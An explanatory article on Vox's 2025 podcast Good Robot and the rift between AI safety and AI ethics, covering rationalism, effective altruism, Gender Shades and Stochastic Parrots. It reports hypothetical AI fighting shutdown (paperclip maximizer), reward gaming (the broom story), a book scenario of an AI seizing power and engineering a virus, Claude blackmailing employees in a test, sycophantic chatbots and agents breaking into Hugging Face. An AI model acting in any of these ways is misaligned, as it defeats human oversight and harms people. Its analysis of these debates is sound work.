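# Good Robot: Vox's 2025 podcast series on the rift between AI safety and AI ethics

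## What is Good Robot, who made it, and what quarrel does it cover?

*Good Robot* is a four-part podcast series about artificial intelligence (AI) that the American news site Vox released in March 2025. Its host, the audio journalist Julia Longoria, set out to learn why some technologists believe that AI could destroy humanity, and why others call that belief a distraction from harm that AI is already doing. Much of the series is about the hostility between the two groups. It is a different show from *The Good Robot*, a podcast on feminism and technology by Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney.

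Vox's Unexplainable and Future Perfect teams made the series. Unexplainable is a podcast about open questions in science, and Future Perfect is a section of Vox's website that grew out of effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. Vox (2025) announced the series on 5 March as an account of the rise of AI and the ideologies of the people who make it, and released a four-minute trailer the same day. The episodes followed on 12, 15, 19 and 22 March on two feeds, Vox's *Unexplainable* and Vox's *Future Perfect*, the second of which had carried nothing new since April 2021. Each episode lasts about 50 minutes in podcast apps, some eight minutes longer than Vox's podcast host lists, probably because of advertisements. The opening episode appeared again in April, on another network's feed, as The TED AI Show's *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025).

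In that first episode, Longoria traces the fear of an AI apocalypse from a blog with a small, devoted readership to the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The episode's title is a phrase that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has used for the machine he hopes to build. "Everything is not awesome" is about technologists who say that AI is hurting people today, and it takes up the question, from the show notes to Vox's *Good Robot #2*, of who is responsible when a robot does bad things. "Let's fix everything" starts from the philosopher Peter Singer's parable of a drowning child, a founding text of effective altruism. The question in the notes to Vox's *Good Robot #3* is whether building AI is the way to do the most good. The last episode, "Who, me?", is about what ordinary people can do to take control as AI spreads.

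The guests come from both sides. The podcast database Rephonic, on its *Future Perfect* page, lists the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Kelsey Piper for the first episode and the AI researchers Margaret Mitchell and Joy Buolamwini for the second. The guests listed for the fourth are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth campaign group Encode Justice.

### Longoria and the production team

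Longoria came from outside the technology press. According to ProPublica, the investigative newsroom that later hired her, she began at local public radio stations in Miami and New York. She went on to host *More Perfect*, a *Radiolab* spin-off about the US Supreme Court, and *The Experiment*, a weekly show she co-created at The Atlantic. Her closest earlier work to the subject was *Rabbit Hole*, a New York Times series she helped launch about what the internet does to people. Vox made her a permanent co-host of *Unexplainable* when it announced *Good Robot*.

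According to the show notes for Vox's *The beliefs AI is built on* (2025), she spent a year asking why the people who promise most from AI are often the same people who warn that it might end the world. On air she calls herself a "normie", internet slang for someone outside a subculture, and admits that she avoided thinking about AI until she took a job at Vox. The first episode opens with her at LessOnline, a gathering of bloggers in the San Francisco Bay Area in the summer of 2024, where she carried a large furry microphone around for three days before she found the nerve to approach the guest she most wanted to interview.

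This stance also shapes how Longoria reports. When people answer her with one hypothetical story after another, she asks them to explain the idea without the story, and she tells the listener when she still doesn't follow. After the release, she continued to describe the subject as an ideological divide. An interview listed as Audible's *AI, “normies,” and ethical consumption algorithms with Julia Longoria* (2025) covers that divide and a grievance closer to her own profession, AI companies' "pilfering" of authors' and journalists' work.

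Gabrielle Berbey produced the series. David Herman designed and mixed the sound and wrote the score, Caitlin PenzeyMoog checked the facts, and Diane Hodson and Katherine Wells edited. The first episode's credits include thanks to Future Perfect founder Dylan Matthews, Vox executive editor Elbert Ventura, and British science writer Tom Chivers, whose book *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* helped inspire it. Longoria, Berbey and Wells have since moved to ProPublica.

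### The two camps

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. In Longoria's example, the next word after "On Monday I went to the grocery" is probably "store". Companies made these models far more capable largely by making them bigger, with more text, computing power and money. No engineer can point to a line of code that accounts for the improvement. Both camps dislike this way of building AI, but for quite different reasons.

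The AI safety camp gives priority to preventing catastrophe from future, more powerful AI. Its members are alarmed that nobody understands how large language models work, because they expect later systems to be much more capable and just as opaque. They mainly fear superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. They think people could lose control of it, which they class as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

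Many in this camp are rationalists, members of a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and LessWrong, a blog meant to teach better reasoning. Piper, who found the blog as a teenager and was a Future Perfect writer at the time of the series, tells Longoria that many of its readers were programmers who thought of the human mind as something with bugs to fix. In 1996, at 17, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity could end hunger, dictatorship and even death, and he thought a superintelligent AI was the way to do it. By about 20 he had decided that such a machine would almost certainly turn out badly, and he has been trying to persuade others ever since.

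Effective altruism brought the camp more people and a lot of money. The movement uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its early causes included global poverty and the treatment of farm animals, but some members came to think that preventing human extinction would do more good than any other cause. Fortune (2022) reported that by November 2022 a single fund, set up that year by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, had pledged $160 million to causes that included a lot of AI safety research.

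The AI safety camp is also split between people who want nobody to build superintelligence under present conditions and people whose job is to build something like it. Piper divides Yudkowsky's message into two claims: AI smarter than humans is achievable and will change the world, and getting it right is extraordinarily difficult. Many readers accepted the first claim but were unconcerned by the second. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with a part in the founding of OpenAI, which Yudkowsky believes is on course for disaster. A group that broke away from OpenAI then formed most of Anthropic, which Fortune describes as wanting both to build powerful models and to work out how to stop them running amok.

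The AI-ethics critics, whom Longoria calls "the AI ethicists", are researchers who prioritize harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias, surveillance and exploited labour. Most of them reject the idea that AI could cause human extinction. They ask what text a large language model was trained on, whose prejudices that text contains, and who bears the burdens of running the model.

Several of the best-known critics worked inside the industry. Mitchell started a small research group at Google called the Ethical AI team and led it with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, as Gebru told the Ford Foundation (2023). Google fired Gebru in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper she had written about AI. She had also raised issues of discrimination in the workplace, according to The Markup. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which does AI research outside the large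 companies.

Two papers did much to define what these researchers stand for, and both are among the readings for Reimagining's podcast interview *Timnit Gebru*. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photo of their face, and found that it made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* (2021), by Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, is the paper at the centre of the dispute at Google.

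Fortune was already calling the split between AI safety and AI ethics "increasingly entrenched and bitter" two weeks before ChatGPT came out, even though both groups warn the public about AI and harshly criticize OpenAI. They are divided partly because they compete for resources. The ethics critics argue that talk of existential risk draws attention, money and regulation away from present harms, which is known as the distraction argument. At the end of the first episode, one of them complains of thought experiments that suck up "all of the money and the resources". Someone who assigns even a modest probability to human extinction will have very different priorities for the same budget, and neither side can concede much on this without abandoning its purpose.

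The industry's history makes the rift worse, because critics who hold AI companies responsible for harm today have little reason to trust a movement whose ideas helped inspire OpenAI and whose members work at several AI companies. Yudkowsky would answer that OpenAI ignored the half of his message that mattered. But outsiders can have trouble distinguishing the movement from the company, and some attendees at LessOnline did work for firms like OpenAI.

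The quarrel also involves race and gender. Fortune described the prominent researchers in AI safety as mostly white and male, and said AI ethics probably had more women and people of colour than other areas of AI research. In the first episode, Longoria recalls that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped popularise the fear of superintelligence, once wrote that he thought Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom has apologised. Critics still cite the remark, and the rationalist community's mostly white membership, as reasons to doubt rationalists' beliefs about AI.

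### The makers' ties to the subject

Future Perfect began as a project to report the news from an effective-altruist point of view. Matthews had already written for Vox about the movement and about his decision to give a kidney to a stranger. The Rockefeller Foundation supported the new section with a $380,000 grant, according to Nieman Lab (2018). Piper recounts in *Future Perfect*, a published talk, that she first heard rumours of the project at an effective-altruism conference in San Francisco, where Matthews was telling people about the grant. The section opened on 15 October 2018. *Vox has a new department*, a launch-day post on the Effective Altruism Forum by one of the section's new staff writers, described the section as dedicated to an effective-altruist perspective on the world.

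Private donors have paid for part of Future Perfect's work ever since. EA Forum's *Future Perfect* entry names the main ones up to 2023:

| Donor | Years |
|---|---|
| Rockefeller Foundation | 2018–2019 |
| James McClave | 2020 |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 2020–2021 |
| BEMC Foundation | 2021–2023 |

McClave was an early investor in Anthropic, and Vox has disclosed in its coverage of that company that the BEMC Foundation is his.

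Bankman-Fried's family foundation also gave Future Perfect money, awarding it $200,000 in August 2022 for a reporting project planned for the following year. Three months later his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Matthews disclosed the grant in an article about the collapse and wrote that the project was on hold. Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed* quotes the article with some scorn. Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant* reports that Vox Media, the parent company, said it would give most of the money to a restitution fund if one was created. Bankman-Fried also led Anthropic's $580 million funding round in 2022.

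Vox (2026) states in its ethics guidelines that support from foundations and individuals does not affect its editorial independence.

Piper, who explains the rationalists to Longoria in the first episode, was both Longoria's colleague at Vox and a member of the rationalist community. Piper herself tells listeners about her ties to the community, saying that she met several of her housemates through the blogs she read at school.

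Vox Media also has a commercial agreement with OpenAI, which it announced in 2024. Longoria mentions it in the first minutes of the series and says she is "not totally sure what it means". Later in the episode, while explaining how companies train language models, she says OpenAI is probably training one on the podcast because of the agreement.

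## How does the series explain the fear of an AI catastrophe?

The fear draws on two arguments, and the series gives each of them an episode. The first episode presents the argument that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be hard to control. The third presents a moral argument that starts with a thought experiment about saving a drowning child and leads to AI as a cause for donors. People who devote their careers to AI safety often rely on both arguments, because believing that AI is dangerous doesn't settle whether it matters more than other problems, such as malaria.

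### The paperclip maximizer

Longoria went to LessOnline, the first official in-person gathering of a blogging community about 15 years old, to find out how people had come to fear an AI apocalypse. More than one attendee brought up a thought experiment called the paperclip maximizer, and one said it had definitely helped persuade them. It is also the hook in the show notes to Vox's *Good Robot #1*, where the question is why so many billionaires are worried about paper clips.

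In Longoria's telling, someone builds a superintelligent AI and gives it the single job of making paperclips, with no limit on how many to make and no rule about what to leave alone. The AI soon learns to make them out of anything within its reach. If people try to switch it off, it fights back, even without a survival instinct, because it can't make paperclips while it is off. It wins because it is smarter than they are and can foresee whatever they try. By the end, everything in the galaxy, including people, has been either destroyed or turned into paperclips.

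The goal is deliberately silly. As The TED AI Show presents it, the rationalists' point is that such a machine could understand art, children and love perfectly well and still not care about them. Intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, an idea Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. The fight over the off switch illustrates instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals would all give an AI reason to gain power and stop others from interfering. A machine tasked with curing cancer would also get further if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off.

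The story can't show that anyone will build such a machine. It assumes that the goal never changes, that the machine never has enough, and that its abilities have no practical limit. In *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, the literary scholar Konstantinou disputes the second assumption, arguing that wanting to cross the street doesn't compel anyone to conquer the city, even if conquest would make the crossing slightly easier. A person has many other wants, though, while a maximizer by definition always prefers one more paperclip. The dispute then depends on whether companies' training methods produce maximizers, which a thought experiment can't settle.

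It is unclear who invented the story. Longoria says that Yudkowsky "helped come up with" it and that Bostrom helped popularize it. Bostrom had published a version by 2003, in an essay on the ethics of advanced AI, and he reached a far larger audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Konstantinou describes the two men as associates, so Longoria's cautious wording seems right. The wording in the show notes is less careful. It refers to "one thinker" who sounded the alarm, though the mathematician I. J. Good was writing about an "intelligence explosion" before Yudkowsky was born.

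Longoria found a different story more helpful. It came from Brian Christian, a writer outside the rationalist community. In it, a father praises his little girl for sweeping a dirty floor. He wanted a clean floor but rewarded the sweeping, so she might tip the dirt back onto the floor and sweep it up again for more praise.

The broom story is closer than the paperclip story to how companies train AI. The paperclip machine does exactly what it was told, whereas the girl has worked out from her rewards what she is supposed to do and got it wrong. An AI that developers reward for good results may likewise learn to collect the reward and miss what they meant by it. When Longoria suggested the comparison to Piper, who was holding her seven-month-old, Piper saw serious similarities and added that a parent wouldn't even want perfect control over a child. But the girl's father can still correct her,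 so the story explains how a goal goes wrong without giving a reason to expect that the mistake would be fatal.

### Yudkowsky's two claims

Piper, Longoria's main guide to these ideas, came to them through fiction. In 2010 she was 15, bored, and reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction, including *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky published in instalments. Konstantinou puts its final length at 660,000 words. In this version, Harry's aunt and uncle are kind and teach him science, and he sets out to fix everything wrong with the world. Piper says Yudkowsky was open about hoping the novel would bring readers to LessWrong. Other people at the gathering had come the same way. A teenager who came to the AI argument through the novel already liked the idea that no problem is too big to think through.

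When Longoria asked for the case without thought experiments, Piper gave her two claims: that superintelligence is achievable, perhaps within our lifetimes, and that getting it right is extremely hard. Yudkowsky had to convince people of AI's power before he could warn them about it, because nobody worries about controlling a machine they think is impossible. Piper recalls that in 2010 the usual view was that AI might be a century away. The computer assistant people knew was Clippy, Microsoft's animated paperclip, which was mostly annoying. But persuading people that AI could be powerful also advertised it. Piper sympathizes with Yudkowsky, but finds it predictable that some people who heard his warning wanted the technology.

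The series includes only a short interview with Yudkowsky. He told Longoria that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything remotely like present conditions, everyone will die. When she asked whether it gratified him that his ideas had entered the mainstream, he replied that they had done so in catastrophic circumstances and said, "I did not get the thing I wanted."

Yudkowsky opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, but not for ever. Piper explains that he saw the best chance in an AI that people understood from the ground up, including the reason for every decision it made. Large language models are the opposite. According to Konstantinou, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares still think a safe superintelligence would ultimately be desirable.

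### What Musk and Altman took from him

The episode's main historical claim is that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, accepted that superintelligence is possible but missed the warning not to build it yet. The evidence that Yudkowsky influenced Musk is circumstantial. Musk met the musician Grimes through a joke about an obscure thought experiment from LessWrong, and in 2014 he tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Longoria first says Musk seems to read the blog, then moments later states as fact that he read the paperclip story. But the tweet begins by recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so his worry may have come from that book.

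Altman himself wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", and added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Konstantinou calls the remark a quip, and Piper thinks it was a little cruel, since Altman was thanking Yudkowsky for something he had tried to prevent. A teasing remark made years later is weak evidence of what motivated Altman in 2015, though he had no obvious reason to credit Yudkowsky falsely.

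Yudkowsky helped to start the AI race in person, as well as through people who took the wrong lesson from his blog. Konstantinou's more specific example is DeepMind, the AI company that Google later bought for at least $400 million. One of its founders, Shane Legg, first took superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky speak. In 2010 Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis gave talks at a conference that Yudkowsky organized. At a cocktail party in Peter Thiel's townhouse, Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major investor with $2.25 million.

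The idea that OpenAI's founders missed his warning is harder to defend. In one episode clip, Musk says they created OpenAI because it is very important for AI to arrive "in a good way". In another, Altman talks about how to make superintelligence safe. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which came out in their later lawsuit, Altman wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority.

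Yudkowsky warns that building superintelligence is very dangerous and that people should therefore hold off. OpenAI's founders said they believed in the danger, but they went ahead because they expected somebody to build it anyway and preferred to do it themselves. They may not have been sincere, since a founder who is raising money has reasons to sound both worried and indispensable. Still, the two sides disagree about whether the world can stop, and Longoria's description of a message "lost in translation" makes this look like a misunderstanding. She is more accurate when she remarks that one way to make sure superintelligence went safely was to try to build it.

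### The missing scenario

People at LessOnline readily estimated "p(doom)", their term for the probability that humanity won't survive. One attendee put it at over 50%, another at 80% or 90%. One wanted to have the best possible time in the next five to ten years. When Longoria asked how the catastrophe would happen, attendees offered more thought experiments. Someone compared it to a 21st-century army defeating an 11th-century one.

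The rationalists reply that it is very hard to say how a catastrophe will happen, and easier to give examples of how it might. An 11th-century general facing a modern army couldn't have described a drone strike, but would have been right to expect defeat. A beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. This answer is fair as far as it goes, because people can know an outcome without knowing how it will come about. But people are sure the grandmaster will win because thousands of games are on record, and nobody has ever seen a superintelligence in action. Without a mechanism to examine, Longoria had no way to judge whether 50% or 90% was nearer the truth, or whether both were far too high.

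Yudkowsky and Soares tried to explain the fear more fully six months after the series, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Konstantinou's review, they argue that developers can't rely on training to give an AI the goals they want, so the danger they describe doesn't depend on anyone giving a machine a foolish order. Evolution favoured humans who ate well in their ancestral environment, but their descendants eat junk food in a different one. Similarly, an AI might act helpfully in training but, once it has more power, turn out to want something "weird and surprising" that has no place for people.

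In the book's scenario, an AI called Sable quietly gathers money and power, sabotages rival AI companies and, with human help, engineers a virus that causes cancer and makes humanity more dependent on Sable. But Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending as a prediction. They write that they can't work out the exact path, "but we know where almost all paths lead". Longoria heard much the same answer at LessOnline.

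Konstantinou finds the analogy with evolution unconvincing. People use birth control and artificial sweeteners for reasons that make sense given their history, so human tastes are far from a random selection of everything a mind could want. The enormous range of possible preferences is little evidence of which ones an AI is likely to have. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to real failures, such as chatbots that flatter deluded users and a simulated test in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail employees. These are good evidence that developers don't fully control what they build, but much weaker evidence that a failure of control would end in extinction. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July. In *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026),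 the journalists count the attack among the warnings they will take seriously.

Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5%, and Soares at above 95%. They want a worldwide ban on frontier AI research, with controls on advanced chips much like those on enriched uranium, and would enforce it even at the risk of nuclear war. Someone who put the odds at 5% could share their worry and still find this plan reckless. The ban may also be hard to enforce. AI developers keep getting more out of less computing power, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a dangerous system might some day fit in a data centre too small for inspectors to find. Altman founded OpenAI on the reasoning that nobody can stop AI development, which is also a reason to doubt that a ban would work.

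### From a drowning child to AI

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer to spend money on malaria. The third episode, "Let's fix everything", is about the moral reasoning that led some people to focus on AI instead. Its title repeats a phrase Piper used in the first episode about the appeal of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Vox's description of the episode covers only where that reasoning starts and ends, with the drowning child and the building of AI. It doesn't name any guests or mention money or Bankman-Fried. The steps in between are familiar from the history of effective altruism.

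Singer made the argument in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. He wrote it in 1971 in response to the starvation of refugees from the Bangladesh Liberation War, according to Toby's introduction to a 2024 question-and-answer session with him on the Effective Altruism Forum. In Singer's example, a passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and can wade in to save the child, but will get muddy clothes. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by must do it. Singer explains this with the principle that anyone who can prevent something very bad, without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, ought to do so. The principle applies however far away the victim is and even if other people could also help. So if a modest donation would save a child abroad, spending the money on luxuries is like walking past the drowning child.

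The pond example doesn't cover which of many children to save first. The philosopher Toby Ord, who started effective altruism with his colleague William MacAskill, added measurement. *I still wanted to help*, a discussion on the website MetaFilter, includes a critic's simple version of Ord's method. In it, a $50 donation pays for 50 pills that each add a year to somebody's life, and the total of 50 years counts as much as saving one drowning child. A donor who adds up benefits this way can rank charities, and the duty to help becomes a search for the most good per dollar.

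Effective altruists apply the same test to careers. Some chose highly paid work so they could give the money away, a controversial strategy called "earning to give", and Bankman-Fried became its most famous example. In *The Drowning Child Problem*, the podcaster Harris discusses the strategy with David Edmonds, who wrote a book about Singer's pond. In the interview *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*, the career advice group 80,000 Hours asks, among other things, whether journalism, Piper's job, is a plausible way to do the most good.

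The next step extends the principle from distant places to distant times. Singer agrees that people neglect future beings much as they neglect those far away. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a priority, also considers how many people could live in the future. If the future could hold a trillion people, an action that cuts the probability of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average, which few malaria charities could match on the same budget.

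Only the last step involves AI, and it depends on the argument in the first episode. A donor has to believe that superintelligence is coming, that it could well kill everyone, and that money spent now can lower the odds. To justify building AI, someone must also believe that the world is safer with a careful developer in the lead. Yudkowsky accepts the first three beliefs but rejects the conclusion that OpenAI's founders drew from them.

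The movement still supports causes other than AI. Making Sense's *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (2026), an interview with MacAskill, covers AI safety alongside global health, animal welfare and pandemic preparedness. It puts the movement's funding at about $2 billion a year, up 50% from a year earlier.

Critics disagree with different steps of the argument. The economist Angus Deaton, whose work Harris and Edmonds also discuss, doubts that foreign aid is effective. If he is right, the analogy between the pond and a donation fails. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* praises much of the movement's ordinary advice on giving, and asks how the movement then became "so strange". Singer told the forum in 2024 that effective altruism's biggest mistake was its emphasis on longtermism. His objection was mostly tactical. He thought people would be less likely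 to join the movement if they believed it was mainly about the far future. The AI-ethics critics use the distraction argument to object to the priorities themselves.

The calculation about a trillion people seems to be the weakest step. It depends on knowing that a particular grant lowers the risk of an unprecedented event by one in a million, when the grant might do nothing or even raise the risk. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need this calculation, because if he is right, the victims will include nearly everyone now alive, and concern for future generations is hardly necessary. One reader at Singer's question session wondered whether worrying about AI was altruism or something closer to self-preservation.

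## What do the AI-ethics critics say, and where does the series end up?

The AI-ethics critics accept neither of Yudkowsky's claims. They doubt that superintelligence is on its way, so they see little point in asking how hard it would be to control. The first episode closes with a few of these critics, including one who dismisses the case for doom as "word salad" and another who worries about "the ways in which AI can kill us slowly". In the notes to the second episode, *Everything is not awesome*, Vox asks whether anyone is taking them seriously. The episode's two listed guests, Mitchell and Buolamwini, have each described a software failure they witnessed that changed the direction of their work.

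### An explosion with a lovely view

The episode's title reverses that of a song from *The Lego Movie*. It probably also refers to a story Mitchell has told about her time at Microsoft, where she worked on software that wrote stories based on sets of photos. When she tried it on pictures of a huge explosion that had injured dozens of people, the story it wrote praised the view. The software had learned from photos that people choose to share, which mostly show things they enjoy, such as sunsets and holidays, so it hadn't learned that a brightly coloured sky could mean people were hurt.

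The problem was what the training photos left out, so adding more photos of the same kind wouldn't have helped. There was no bug to find, and no single photo was wrong.

Rationalists could use this story too, because the software, like the girl with the broom, learned something that fitted its training but was not what its developers wanted. Yudkowsky worries about the same failure in a machine that nobody can correct, while Mitchell focuses on the data, which people selected and could select differently.

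Much of the critics' practical work aims to make that selection more careful. A 2020 paper by Eun Seo Jo and Gebru discusses what AI researchers could learn from archivists, who have long experience of deciding what to collect and recording why. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, stating its intended uses and how well it works for different groups of people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now publish much longer documents of this kind with their major models, and AI safety researchers search them for signs of dangerous behaviour.

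### Gender Shades

As a graduate student at MIT, Buolamwini was building a mirror that would lay digital images over her reflection. The face-tracking software didn't detect her face until she put on a white mask.

She and Gebru wanted to know whether commercial products had similar problems, but the standard collections of test photos were of little use because roughly 80% or more of the faces in them were lighter-skinned. So for *Gender Shades* they gathered photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by sex and by skin type on a six-point scale from dermatology, and ran them through gender-guessing software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

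Overall, the three products were right 88% to 94% of the time, but these averages hid very large differences. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the same companies in August 2018, about six months after the study came out, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the error rates from both rounds.

| Company | Lighter-skinned men, first test | Darker-skinned women, first test | Darker-skinned women, second test |
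|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |

An error rate of 35% is very poor on a question with two answers, since a coin toss would be wrong half the time. The rapid improvement suggests the companies could have fixed much of the problem earlier. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon's software, which the original study had left out. It misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Public criticism seems to have influenced the companies it named much more than their competitors.

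Amazon objected that guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognizing who they are, which is what police use the technology for. That is true, and *Gender Shades* doesn't measure mistaken identifications, but they do happen. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter on video. That June, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, Amazon paused police use of its product, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell face recognition to American police until there was a federal law governing it. Microsoft later retired its gender classifier.

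Buolamwini herself has often pointed out another limit of the study. Software that recognizes everyone equally well is also better at surveillance. A company can fix its error rates without addressing whether anyone should use the product.

### The stochastic parrots paper

Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in 2020, when the largest language models were still mostly research projects. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a model that strings words together according to how often they occur together in its training text, without reference to their meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance.

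"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that training ever larger models uses a lot of energy, and that poor countries would suffer much of the environmental harm while rich ones got most of the benefit. It also warned that companies were collecting more text than anyone could examine, on the assumption that something as big as the internet must contain every point of view. Gebru told The Markup that it doesn't, because some people have much more access to the internet than others, so a model absorbs the dominant views. A model also lags behind social movements such as Black Lives Matter, because it learned from text written before them.

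Their last main concern was that readers assume a fluent sentence has a thought behind it, and stop checking. Gebru's example is a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" on Facebook. Facebook's software translated it as "attack them", and police arrested him. A clumsier translation might have made someone suspicious.

Google and Gebru disagree about nearly everything that followed. According to Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, she submitted the paper for internal approval a day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Managers asked her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Dean said Gebru then set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone who had reviewed the paper, and that Google refused and accepted her resignation.

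Gebru says she never resigned. She had offered to discuss a leaving date if Google refused her conditions, and while she was on holiday she learned she no longer had a job. Her colleagues disputed the two-week rule, saying that nearly half of such papers went to reviewers with a day's notice or less. Gebru told the Ford Foundation that, as far as she knew, Google had hired her to do this kind of work.

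Mitchell lost her job in February 2021. Google said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. News reports said she had been using a program to search her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The paper came out the next month with its fourth author listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The introduction to *Why You Shouldn't Believe the AI Hype*, an interview with Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna on the feminist podcast The Good Robot, says that Google "allegedly" fired both women over the paper. The qualification is sensible in Mitchell's case because Google gave a separate reason, but even Google's account of Gebru's departure begins with the paper.

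The paper was right to warn about growing energy use, though one of its figures was badly wrong. It repeated an estimate that one unusually elaborate training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which Google researchers later calculated was about 88 times too high. But total demand has grown enormously. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI.

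The warning about bias has held up well. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models the same content in African American English and standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical murder trials, sentenced them to death more often. Training on human feedback had made the models more polite about Black people when asked directly, but this did not remove the prejudice.

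The warning about fluency soon proved right. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, announced that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, and many users have since formed attachments to chatbots or relied on wrong answers that sounded confident.

The parrot comparison has aged worst. Language models now write working software and prove theorems that mathematicians had left open, and it is hard to describe that as haphazard stitching. A defender can say that the paper was about models that learn only from text, and that companies have since added training that rewards correct answers. That defense holds for the paper's argument about meaning. But anyone who took the word "parrot" as a guide to what these systems would be able to do was badly misled, and this is the question the AI safety camp got right.

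### Does the fear of extinction crowd out everything else?

Another speaker in the first episode calls existential risk "an enormous distraction from the actual harms". Gebru had made a similar case in *Wired* on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, in an essay on effective altruism's "dangerous brand" of AI safety. The essay is among the readings for *Is ethical AI possible?*, an interview with her on another Vox podcast.

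The evidence for the distraction argument differs for attention, money and regulation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias. In every group, people were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

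This is good evidence that the public doesn't have a fixed supply of worry, but it has much less bearing on the critics' main complaint. The participants read a few headlines and answered questions straight away. They didn't have to choose which researchers to fund or which bill to debate. A legislature can pass only so many laws in a year, and a minister who is sincerely concerned about both kinds of risk may have time for only one summit.

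The critics' complaint about "all of the money" is an exaggeration. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor to AI safety, gave it roughly $50 million in 2023. That November, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, much of it on present harms. Their promise was spread over several years, so it isn't comparable with one year's grants, but the critics clearly had wealthy supporters too. The complaint made more sense in 2022. Gebru's institute had opened in December 2021 with $3.7 million, a small fraction of what Bankman-Fried's fund alone pledged within a year.

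It is also unclear whether one camp's money would otherwise have gone to the other. A donor who gives to AI safety to prevent extinction might well choose pandemic preparedness next, and would be much less likely to choose work on the harms of face recognition. Both camps' budgets are tiny compared with the $109 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index.

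The argument is strongest on regulation. When the British government held the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it focused the programme on the most advanced models and their possible catastrophic dangers. More than 100 trade unions, charities and experts signed a letter calling the event a missed opportunity and complaining that it shut out the people AI was already affecting. But the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, addresses both concerns. It restricts face recognition, regulates hiring software and sets rules for models that pose "systemic risk".

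Some critics go further and suspect that companies like talking about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful and delays regulation that would cost them money. One piece of evidence against this is that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm.

### Eugenics, utopia and bad faith

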